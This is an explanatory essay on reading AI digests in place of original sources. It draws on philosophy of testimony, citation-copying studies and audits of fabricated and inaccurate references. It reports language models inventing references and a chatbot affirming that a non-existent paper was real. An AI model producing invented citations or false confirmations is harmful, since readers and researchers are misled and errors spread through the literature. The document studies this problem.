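# Relying on AI Digests Instead of Sources: What Citation Errors, Unread References and Experiments Predict

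## Knowledge at second hand and what AI digests change

Many people now learn what a study, an article or a web page contains by reading an AI-written summary, without opening the original. For example, someone might use a search engine to find out whether laetrile, a substance once sold as a cancer treatment, works against tumours. A paragraph above the search results states that clinical studies found no benefit, with a couple of links at the end. The reader accepts this without opening the links and later repeats it to a friend. The answer is correct, but the reader does not know how many patients the researchers treated, what they measured or how sure they were, and would have accepted and repeated a wrong answer in the same way.

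The clinical study here is the *source*, the original document in which someone presents a finding, an argument or a report. The paragraph is a *digest*, any shorter text that people read in place of a source. Abstracts, press releases and the sentence in which one paper cites another are digests too. An *AI digest* is a summary or answer that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes from one or more sources. An *AI Overview* is the AI digest that Google shows on some search result pages. Philosophers call it *testimony* when a person learns something because someone else says it.

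Scientists have long copied references from one another's papers, read only the abstracts, and repeated what a third paper says a study found, all without AI. Their recorded mistakes are of two kinds. A *reference error* is a mistake in the details that identify a work. For example, the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is on pages 335 to 349 of a volume of *The Journal of Philosophy*, but the heading of Galinon and Georgel's French translation, *J. Hardwig, Dépendance épistémique (traduction)* (2024), gives the pages as "3335-349". A *quotation error* is a citation whose source does not support the claim attached to it, whether or not any words are quoted. Citing Hardwig's essay for the claim that laypeople must always accept what experts tell them would be a quotation error, even with every digit correct, because Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse when the expert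 has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. The wrong page number wastes a minute of the reader's time, whereas the false attribution changes what the reader believes, and a working link to the right document does not prevent that.

### Hardwig, Locke and Hume on relying on others

Reading the study itself may be sound advice for a single question, such as the one about laetrile, but Hardwig gives reasons why it fails as a general rule. He believes many things without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

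According to Hardwig, a person B who lacks evidence for a proposition p can still have good reasons to think that another person, A, has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons concern A, not p, so they add nothing to the evidence for p. The case against laetrile, for example, rests on clinical data, and it gets no stronger when B discovers that A has seen the data. If a rival expert holds data pointing the other way, only A's data can count against that data, not B's confidence in A. A chain of people relying on one another is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

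Hardwig nonetheless holds that B's belief is rational. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each could check a smaller share of what was known. Someone who tried to think everything through alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. B can sensibly ask other experts about the expert, but that only adds more people B has to trust.

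Researchers are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team looked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the text. Hardwig concludes that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority. He also grants that a person can have good reasons for trusting someone else's claim when it is false, and even when the other person has no good reasons for it.

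John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), had trusted such chains of repetition less. English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the witnesses to it, and Locke thought the same rule held for testimony in general. A credible man's account of what he knows is good proof, a second man's report of that account is weaker, and a third man's report of the second is weaker still. Hundreds of later citations cannot make a claim more certain than its single original witness made it, because each writer who repeats it may misquote from passion, interest, inattention or misunderstanding. Locke observed that people commonly do the opposite and treat a statement as more certain the longer others have repeated it. He wrote that anyone who has checked a few citations knows how little credit quotations deserve when the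 originals are missing, and that "quotations of quotations" deserve less.

In the same chapter, Locke suggests that almost nobody has the leisure, patience and means to collect the proofs of most of their opinions. He therefore agrees with Hardwig that people must rely on others, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Locke adds that people should trust a report less the further it is from its original source, and that those who have examined their opinions least tend to hold them most stubbornly.

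Half a century later David Hume took up the worry about distance in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that belief is a kind of vividness that passes from an original impression to connected ideas and weakens a little at every step. Ancient history reaches modern readers through so many copies that, by this theory, nobody should now believe that Julius Caesar existed. Yet people do, and Hume expected them still to do so after a thousand ages. He answered that the links are all of one kind and depend on "the fidelity of Printers and Copyists". Somebody who understands how one edition passes into the next understands every later step too, so the mind runs along the whole series without doubting each part.

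This mainly explains why belief survives. It justifies the belief only to the extent that printers copy faithfully, and Hume attached two conditions that matter for digests. He conceded that if each link in the chain were merely probable, every history and tradition would eventually lose all its force. He also said that belief could not last through a long chain whose links differed from one another and each needed separate thought.

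Digests meet neither condition. A printer who resets a page tries to change nothing, whereas the writer of a digest has to cut some of the content and reword the rest. An author condensing a study into an abstract, a press officer turning the abstract into an announcement and a language model producing a paragraph from the announcement all do this differently, and knowing how well one of them does it reveals little about the next. Locke's discount therefore applies to digests in a way that it does not apply to reprints. Its size should depend on how many steps there are and how often each introduces an error. An AI digest that draws directly on the study is only one step away from it, closer than a news story based on a press release.

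### How a search engine produces an AI digest

In May 2026 Google announced a guide for website owners that describes how AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, work. The model first turns the reader's question into several related queries that run at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the additional queries might be about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing them.

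Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve relevant, recent pages from the index, the company's stored catalogue of the web. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it, Google is allowed to show an extract from it in search results, and its site takes part in the AI features. Next, the model writes an answer using information from these pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and it is meant to base the answer on documents instead of on what the model learned in training. Finally, the system shows links to pages that Google says support the answer.

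This procedure does not guarantee that the retrieved pages include the study. The study may be missing from the index, or it may rank below a hospital leaflet and two news stories that mention it. The model then summarizes other summaries, and a reader cannot tell from the confident wording how many of them separate the digest from the study. Readers can find out by following the links. But a link only identifies a page that the system has matched to a statement, and researchers can determine whether the page supports the statement only by comparing the two.

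A reader can also get an AI digest by uploading a paper to a chatbot and asking for a summary. The model then works from a known document and doesn't have to search for one. If a chatbot answers without consulting any document, there may be no source to go back to.

### What sets AI digests apart from older ones

Each research team writes its own abstract and each university press office its own releases, so the mistakes in these older digests are at least scattered. A few AI systems now write digests for a very large part of the public. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. By October, Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini app, had also passed 1 billion, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the company's own counts,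 and they shouldn't be added together because the groups overlap. If a system tends to drop a certain sort of caveat, it may drop it for everyone who asks. The result is *correlated error*, in which many people make the same mistake because they all relied on the same digest, and it is much more serious when a system has this many users.

Two people who ask about the same study may not see the same text. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (2026), reported Pichai's figure that questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, which leaves more room for an answer that fits one person's case. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* announced in January 2026 that paying subscribers in the United States could choose to connect their email and photographs to AI Mode. Someone shopping for a coat might then get suggestions suited to Chicago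 in March, because the system had found a flight confirmation. The announcement's examples concern shopping, holidays and amusement, not research findings, but personalisation affects who can catch a mistake. Everyone who reads a misleading abstract sees the same text, and any of them can write to the journal, whereas only one reader can check a paragraph composed for that reader alone. A mistake can therefore be widespread without appearing in any shared text where somebody could point it out.

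The remaining difference is that an AI digest has no identifiable author. Hardwig's layperson cannot judge an expert's evidence but can ask whether the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in good faith or is giving in to pressure from colleagues, and can ask other experts about the person's reputation. All these checks need an identifiable speaker. An abstract has named authors, and a press release comes from an institution the reader can contact. A company runs the system that produces an AI digest, but no person has read the study and put their name to the text. In its January announcement, Google acknowledged that mistakes can happen and invited users to correct the system in a follow-up message or give the answer a "thumbs down", which provides the company with information but does not give the reader an author to question.

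However, researchers can test an AI system with thousands of questions, which they couldn't do with a press officer, and a good record on such tests would be the kind of reason for trust that Hardwig has in mind. Readers of AI digests can also often reach the source with one click, which newspaper readers never could. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that Google's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. But if "billions" means two or three, that is only roughly one click a week for each monthly user of AI Overviews, counting clicks for every purpose, including shopping.

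### What the evidence has to settle

Whether relying on AI digests does harm depends on what happens to errors, framing and dissent when people don't read the sources. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google acknowledges problems with all three. The document describes an early version of AI Mode, running on a model that Google has since replaced, so it is a guide to the types of failure but not to their current frequency.

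Google wrote that the system might misinterpret web content or miss context. If nobody notices such a mistake, it can pass into the next person's essay, article or conversation. Opening the source would expose many of these mistakes, so how many spread depends partly on how many readers open it.

Misleading framing is harder to catch, because a digest can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. It may leave out a hedge, or present a result about one group of patients as if it applied to everybody. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In Google's example, a person who asks why an iguana is a good pet may get a different answer from a person who asks why it is not.

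Researchers often put their doubts in the body of a paper, and other teams often publish conflicting results. A short answer has little room for either. Google warned that when the vast majority of web material takes one view, the answer may reflect that imbalance. Researchers need to establish whether minority findings and objections still reach people who read only the answer, and whether they reach enough of them for a mistaken majority view to be corrected.

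Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none is sufficient alone. For decades, citation studies have traced copied references and compared citing sentences with the papers they cite. These studies follow errors over years, but the errors were made by human authors. Other researchers have compared abstracts and press releases with the full papers, or have passed a text from person to person, and lately from model to model, to see what is lost. Audits compare AI digests with their sources, which is the most direct test available, though the products change within months. Browsing records show how often people click, and experiments with readers measure what they come to believe. Mathematical models show what would follow from given rates of error and copying. Finally, journals, newsrooms and courts have tried *verification norms*, shared rules about who must check a claim against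 its source and when, and some of them have recorded the results and the resources required.

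## Copied misprints and references to papers that do not exist

A wrong page number can reveal where an author found a reference. If one paper gives a page as 118 instead of 1181, and dozens of later papers also give 118, some of their authors probably copied the reference from another paper's list. Copying a correct reference introduces no error to trace, but researchers can use the repeated misprints to estimate how common copying is overall.

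### Estimating copying from repeated misprints

The best-known estimate comes from *Read before you cite!* (2002), by Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles. They looked up a celebrated 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless in a citation database. Of its roughly 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint. These included only 45 distinct misprints, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

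The simplest estimate uses only the total of 196 misprinted citations and the 45 distinct misprints among them. Somebody had to make each of the 45 misprints first. The other 151 citations repeated a misprint already in print, so Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that the citing authors had copied it. They gave the first 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that these authors had used the original paper. By this estimate, 45 out of 196, or about 23%, did not copy.

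Some of the 45 may also have been copying, and mistyped the reference as they did so. But in a popular version of the argument, *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006), Simkin and Roychowdhury reached almost the same figure without assuming anything about the 45. Each misprint was repeated an average of 151/45, or about 3.4, times. Someone who copies a reference doesn't know whether it is correct, so people should copy correct references just as often. Each reference taken from the original therefore has about 3.4 copies, and the originals make up 1 in 4.4 of the total, again 23%.

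Their full model describes how the list of citations grows. Each new author comes across the 1973 paper in the reference list of an earlier paper, chosen at random. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original. Otherwise the author copies them from the list. In both cases the author makes a fresh misprint with probability M. If N is the number of citations so far and T is the number with a misprint, the chance that the next citation has one is

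M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N.

The first term is the chance of a fresh slip, and the second is the chance of faithfully copying a reference that was already wrong. As citations accumulate, the misprinted share T/N moves towards the level at which this expression equals T/N itself:

T/N = M / (R + M − MR).

If nobody copied, R would be 1 and the misprinted share would equal M. For the 1973 paper, M is about 1% (45 fresh misprints in 4,300 citations), but the misprinted share is 4.6% (196 in 4,300). Copying accounts for the difference, and solving the equation gives R = 0.22.

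This still assumes that the misprinted share has reached its final level. The first reference is correct, so the share starts at zero and climbs slowly, and after 4,300 citations it is still below that level. People must therefore copy more than the formula for the final level implies. Simkin and Roychowdhury corrected for this and obtained R = 0.17. Their widely repeated figure of about 20% is a round number between the two results.

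In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the exercise with twelve well-known physics papers, since one paper was too little evidence for a claim about scientists in general. They simulated the growth of each paper's citation list a million times for each of several values of R. The estimates of R for individual papers ranged from 10% to 49%, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce if R were the same for all twelve. Assuming it was the same, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that R was below 34%.

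These were all famous papers, which authors constantly see in other people's reference lists. An author is more likely to find a little-cited paper directly. Simkin and Roychowdhury adjusted for this using citation data from a large physics journal, and estimated that about 33% of citations across the literature came from someone who had consulted the original.

### Whether copying a reference means not reading the paper

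News reports treated the 20% as the share of scientists who read what they cite. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, objected in *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He had often read a paper one day and looked up its publication details elsewhere on another day. A misprint copied this way doesn't show whether he had read the paper.

Simkin and Roychowdhury anticipated part of this. In their first report they argued that, before the internet, copying a reference from a list took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone holding the original had no reason to use the list. They also thought that anyone who tracked down the paper through a misprinted reference would probably notice the misprint. Neither argument covers Felten's habit of reading first and filling in the details later. In the 2005 paper they accepted that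 the inference from copying a reference to not reading the paper "can not be rigorously proved" and defended it as the simplest explanation.

Their definition of a reader also means that the figure doesn't measure how many people read the paper. They counted as a reader anybody who had at least consulted a trusted source for the details, either the paper itself or a widely used database, so someone who took the reference from a database and never opened the paper would count. R therefore measures where the page numbers came from. True readership could be higher, because some people who copied the reference had read the paper, or lower, because some who didn't copy it had not.

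*How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), an item in the newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity, reports that another physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share of readers at 50%. The newsletter doesn't name the physicist or give a calculation. The two figures need not conflict. If 20% of authors used the original and three in eight of the others had read the paper before copying its details, half of all authors would have read it.

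Stegmann (2002) raised a more technical objection on SIGMETRICS, a mailing list for people who study citations. In *Read before you cite!*, a message with the same title as the paper, Stegmann pointed out that the database might have introduced some of the misprints itself. The most common misprint gave the page as 118 instead of 1181. Stegmann could open five of the 78 papers that supposedly contained it, and three of them had printed 1181 correctly. If that proportion held for all 78, most instances of this misprint, the most striking evidence of copying, would be data-entry errors.

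Simkin and Roychowdhury responded by checking 88 of the misprinted citations in the original articles. The misprint was there in 72 cases, but in the other 16 (18%) the citing authors had given the volume, page and year correctly. Simkin and Roychowdhury considered this error rate tolerable. Their sample is much larger than Stegmann's, but it covers misprints of all kinds, whereas he looked only at the most common one. The most pessimistic assumption would be to discard all 78 instances of page 118. That leaves 44 distinct misprints among a total of 118, which raises the simple estimate to 37% but still implies that most citing authors copied.

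They examined two other explanations. Some authors repeat their own mistake from one paper to the next, and removing these repeats raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Authors could also make the same slip independently. In the first report, they dismissed this too quickly by putting the odds of a matching slip in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000, although only 36 four-digit sequences differ from the correct one by a single digit. The later paper used more realistic odds of about 1 in 50. At those odds, 196 misprints would include about four copies of any one mistake, not 78.

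Copied wording is stronger evidence of an unread source than copied numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an earlier study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who traced a passage from a book by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. An author who had read the book might still copy a page number from another paper's reference list, but someone with the book open would be unlikely to copy the quotation from another paper. Seven papers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the copied distortions changed the passage's meaning as well as its details.

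Copying also affects what a large number of citations can prove. Simkin and Roychowdhury modeled scientists who pick three papers at random, cite them, and copy a quarter of the references in each. No paper in this model is better than any other, yet one in 600 gets more than 500 citations. At that rate, about 40 of 24,000 papers would pass 500, and 44 did in a real set of roughly that size from the journal *Physical Review D*. The match means that hundreds of citations can build up without hundreds of people having examined the work, though it doesn't prove that the 44 were ordinary papers. This supports Locke's view that repetition adds nothing to what the first witness established.

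### The phantom reference

A copied misprint still refers to a real paper, but a *non-existent reference* cites a work that was never written. Felten's defence is weaker for these references, because nobody can have read such a work.

Researchers were citing a paper that does not exist before AI writing tools were available. Pieter Kroonenberg saw a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in a journal's instructions for authors. He tried to find the article, but neither it nor the journal named in the reference existed. Elsevier, the publisher, had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 records citing it in Web of Science, a major citation database.

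Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, and most of those had appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of proceedings. Harzing found a conference template that ended with the made-up reference as an example. Some authors had evidently typed their papers into such a template and forgotten to delete the example. Before publishing *The "phantom reference"* (2017), Retraction Watch, a website that follows errors and misconduct in science, asked several of the authors for an explanation. All of them blamed a mistake, and one thought he had confused two similar references.

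In this case, most authors probably made the same mistake because they had started from the same template, not because they had copied from each other. This is correlated error on a small scale. The mistake appeared in less than 0.5% of nearly 85,000 Procedia papers, but so many people used the template that it became common in absolute terms.

Forgetting to delete an example does not explain every citation of the phantom. Harzing also examined the most-cited papers that listed it. Of the twelve she could open, eight cited it to support a statement about something completely different. About forty of the 398 citing papers had appeared in established journals, and some cited it on semiconductors, blood pressure or resistance to cancer drugs. Harzing (2019) reported in *The phantom reference strikes again* that the total had passed 500. Of eleven recent journal articles she could open, eight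 again cited it to support an unrelated statement.

Harzing suspected that numbered references were partly to blame, perhaps together with a fault in typesetting software. A sentence about blood pressure ends with "[1]", and neither the author nor the editor notices that the first item in the list has changed. If she is right, the authors may have had a real, suitable source in mind, and the sentences may be true. The phantom reference shows that nobody compared the sentence with the list before publication, but not whether the sentence was wrong.

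### Counting non-existent references since 2023

Language models can produce convincing references to papers that do not exist, complete with authors, journal and page numbers. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated. This rate is for an older model's unchecked output. Researchers have to examine the reference lists of published work to learn how many such references reach the scientific literature.

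Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) consist of preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the team sampled 10% of the recent ones.

The team used a program to extract the title from each reference and search for it in two large catalogues of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched. The team looked for these in Google Scholar and accepted a title if there was a clear record of it or if several papers cited it consistently.

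Some titles still had no match, which can happen with real papers because catalogues have gaps and programs misread unusual formats. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before language models came into wide use as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. They attribute only the excess over the baseline to invention by AI. They can estimate how many references in a collection do not exist, but they cannot tell which of the unmatched ones were invented.

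| Archive | Main fields | Estimated non-existent share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 non-existent references in these four archives for 2025. They consider this a lower bound, partly because the method misses any invented reference that has a real title. The Google Scholar rule also lowers the count, because an invented work counts as genuine once several papers have cited it. The audit therefore misses the invented references that have been copied most.

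Other patterns support the link to language models. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated share was higher where more abstracts had the stylistic marks of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. Most affected papers had a few non-existent references among many real ones, so a handful of careless authors with wholly invented lists could not account for the increase. The mix suggests that authors asked a model for suggestions and didn't look all of them up. These authors also tended to have published less than others in their field.

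Moderation and journal review removed only some of the non-existent references. Nearly 31,000 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected contained more of these references than the accepted ones, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still passed moderation. This is not surprising, because the moderators do not systematically check reference lists. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there, even though editors, reviewers and the authors themselves had all had another chance to search for the titles.

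The invented references also tended to credit prominent researchers. When the name on one matched a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also disproportionately named prominent authors. That bias matters more for the literature, because genuine references are far more numerous and checking for non-existent titles would not reveal it.

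### Why the Lancet audit found far fewer

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025, and by the opening seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277.

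The share of affected papers thus grew about tenfold. News reports gave a 12-fold increase, which appears to count the references instead of the papers. For example, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, gives 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 51.3 at the end of 2025.

Topaz's team and Zhao's each examined about 2.5 million papers. Topaz's team found only 4,046 non-existent references in just over three years, while Zhao's estimated twice that number for PubMed Central in a single month. Zhao's August 2025 rate works out at about 14 non-existent references per 100 PubMed Central papers, compared with about 0.5 per 100 in Topaz's figures for the end of that year.

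Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the methods in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and show that they explain much of this gap. Topaz's team looked up each reference by its identifier, the code a database assigns to a paper, and compared the title of the paper they found with the title in the reference list. If the two differed and the listed title was in none of four databases, they classed the reference as fabricated. If the listed title did exist, they recorded a reference error. They left out about 28 million of the 126 million references because these had no usable identifier, so their count misses any invented reference without one.

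Zhao's team included references with or without identifiers and counted a statistical excess. This method catches more fabricated references, but it can also count real ones whose titles became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, such as a language model rewording a title while formatting a list. Topaz's team reported only references that were very likely fabricated, and CIDRAP puts the precision of their system at 91%. Practical Neurology notes that they did not estimate how many they had missed.

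A count from a smaller sample suggests that the Lancet figures are well below the true level. For *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with a company that screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and the journal's staff checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, compared with 0.2% (one in 458) in Topaz's figures for the same year, although the *Nature* sample covered all subjects. If the same rate held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such references.

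Both large audits show a steep rise from mid-2024. Topaz and his colleagues did not determine the cause, but they mention language models, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

### Audits of computing conferences

In a smaller audit, researchers can check every suspicious case by hand. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Automatic title matching left 2,950 papers with at least one doubtful reference, and they then searched for those works by hand. They found 20 papers with a non-existent reference in 2024 (about 0.3% of papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.6%). The share was 3.7% at the last conference of 2025. Researchers in this field know better than most that language models invent references,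 so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be the main reason. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 also found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

Research on computing education had fewer cases. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 for invented ones. They classed a reference as invented only if repeated searches failed to find the work as described and the details were demonstrably false. They found 30 such references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

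Only 13 of the 30 were complete inventions. The other 17 combined the title of a real paper with false details, and each listed at least one author who had not written it. One correctly named a well-known paper on AI code generation but wrongly attributed it to three prominent researchers. An audit that searches only for titles, as Zhao's did, would accept most references of this kind. If the same mixture is common elsewhere, the largest count available would omit more than half of the references with invented details.

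### How an invented work comes to look real

Copying and invention can also reinforce each other. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it has never found but that other papers cite, which is useful for old books that exist only in print. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent education paper that had such an entry and 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although Tay, a librarian, doubted the dates because the papers were of poor quality. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, it replied that the work was real and pointed to a page that only cited it. A person who searches for the reference to verify it can make the same mistake.

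A non-existent reference does not prove that its author used AI. Sakai and colleagues found that authors had cited a paper that Google Scholar listed as presented at ACL 2024 but that was not in the proceedings. Someone could have imported the Google Scholar entry into a reference manager without using a language model, though they would still have cited a paper without opening it.

References to papers that do not exist damage some citing papers more than others. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who detects fabricated papers, learned in early 2026 that a paper in a dental journal had cited him for a *Nature* article he did not recognise. Naddaf and Quill report that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, which was a corrupted version of one to a real preprint of his. The journal corrected it, and a co-author said that the paper's conclusions were unaffected. In contrast, Topaz's team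 found a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references they could check were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic and were credited to real urologists, but they gave readers no way to confirm the claims they were cited for.

Neither Topaz's team nor Zhao's checked whether the sentences citing these references were true. Both teams also accepted every reference to a real paper, regardless of what it was cited to support. Zhao and colleagues think real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented papers, and harder to detect.

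## How often cited papers fail to support the claim, and how such claims spread

Someone who knows the field has to read a paper to tell whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Medical researchers have checked citations this way since the 1980s, and their audits are the best record of how often authors misreport what they cite.

### Comparing the citing sentence with its source

The auditors are usually specialists who choose several journals in their field and randomly sample references from the articles. For each reference, they find the sentence that cites it and judge whether the cited paper supports that sentence. In the better audits, two people do this independently. Auditors call an error major if the cited paper contradicts the claim, fails to support it or concerns something else, and minor if the error leaves the main point intact.

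Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives examples of citations that don't support the claim. One article cited a paper by Lowe as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer, but Lowe had written about treatment and never mentioned causes. In another article, researchers wrote that the people they studied had average blood lead levels below those usually associated with poor kidney function. They cited an experiment in which rats poisoned with lead when young still had poor kidney function after their blood lead had fallen to normal. That result is a reason to doubt that low blood lead means healthy kidneys.

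Mogull's example of a minor error is a statement that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) were not associated with later cancer, when the source had examined only breast cancer. This is an *overgeneralisation*, a result stated for a wider group or setting than the study covered. Calling it minor is debatable, since it would badly mislead someone interested in lung cancer.

Auditors often disagree about such cases. They measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, found an average kappa of 0.76 among the audits that reported it. But in the one audit that gave separate figures, kappa was only 0.26 for minor errors. The rates for major errors are therefore more trustworthy than those for minor errors.

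Auditors also disagree about whether to count secondary quotations as errors. In a secondary quotation, an author cites a review article for a result that came from another study. The claim may well be correct, but a reader who opens the review finds another citation instead of the data.

### Why the estimate fell from one in four to one in six

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 audits and estimated that 25.4% of references involved a quotation error. Two years later, Mogull estimated 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas (2025) then updated their work with 18 newer audits in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* and estimated 16.9%.

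| Review | Audits | Errors divided by | All quotation errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotations | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations | 16.9% | 8.0% |

Most of the difference comes from what the researchers divided by, rather than from authors becoming more careful. An article lists each source once but may cite it several times for different claims. Researchers in this field call each citing statement a quotation. Four of Mogull's audits reported totals for both references and quotations, averaging 1.66 quotations per reference. Suppose auditors sample 100 references, cited in 166 places, and find 24 errors. The error rate is 24% if they divide by references and 14.5% if they divide by quotations.

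Mogull's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted against references or quotations. The 804 errors amount to 24.1% of the 3,337 references but 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations. Mogull also excluded secondary quotations, whose rate was 10.4% in the audits that recorded them, and focused on articles reporting original research.

Baethge and Jergas adopted the new denominator in 2025, using a ratio of 1.56, and also applied it to their original 28 audits. This lowered the 25.4% to 17.0%, almost identical to the result for all 46. They found no trend across quotations published between 1984 and 2022, either for major errors or for errors of any kind, so four decades of published warnings had not measurably reduced the error rate. Because the data end before chatbots came into wide use, they provide a human baseline for judging AI digests.

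The correction may go too far, however. Many auditors recorded only one error for each reference, often the worst, so dividing by all the quotations counts the others as correct even though some may have been wrong. Consistent with this, the error rate was 12.7% in the 22 audits for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. The rates of major errors were 6.1% and 10.5%. The two groups of audits may differ in other ways, but the 24 with a known number of quotations deserve more weight. They suggest that about a fifth of quotations in medical papers are wrong in some respect and a tenth are seriously wrong, somewhat more than the headline figures.

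The rate at which cited papers fail to support the claim varies widely between audits. After Mogull recalculated the rates, they ranged from 4.1% in psychiatry to 34.2% in orthopaedics. A second orthopaedic audit, of articles published a year or two later, found only 17.9%. The two orthopaedic teams had sampled some of the same journals and got nearly the same results for those, so much of the gap probably came from the other journals they chose.

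A journal's prestige offers little protection against citation errors. Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for frequently cited journals to have fewer errors. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals 'wrong or misleading'* (2020) reports that Smith and Cumberledge checked some 250 citations from five leading general science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and found that a quarter did not support the claim. In half of these failures, the citing authors had attached a reference to a statement that no outside source could confirm, such as a description of their own methods. The remaining failures were about 12% of the sample.

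### Errors that reach a paper through other papers

Some sources attract far more errors than others. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* found that 70% of citations of a 2020 paper on adding folic acid to food were inaccurate, compared with 12.3% for 19 other papers from the same laboratory. Most of the errors in the comparison group were secondary quotations. Researchers tend to audit a single paper because they have already noticed people misquoting it, so Baethge and Jergas sensibly left such audits out of their averages. But one paper would be unlikely to collect so many more errors than others from the same laboratory if authors made their mistakes independently.

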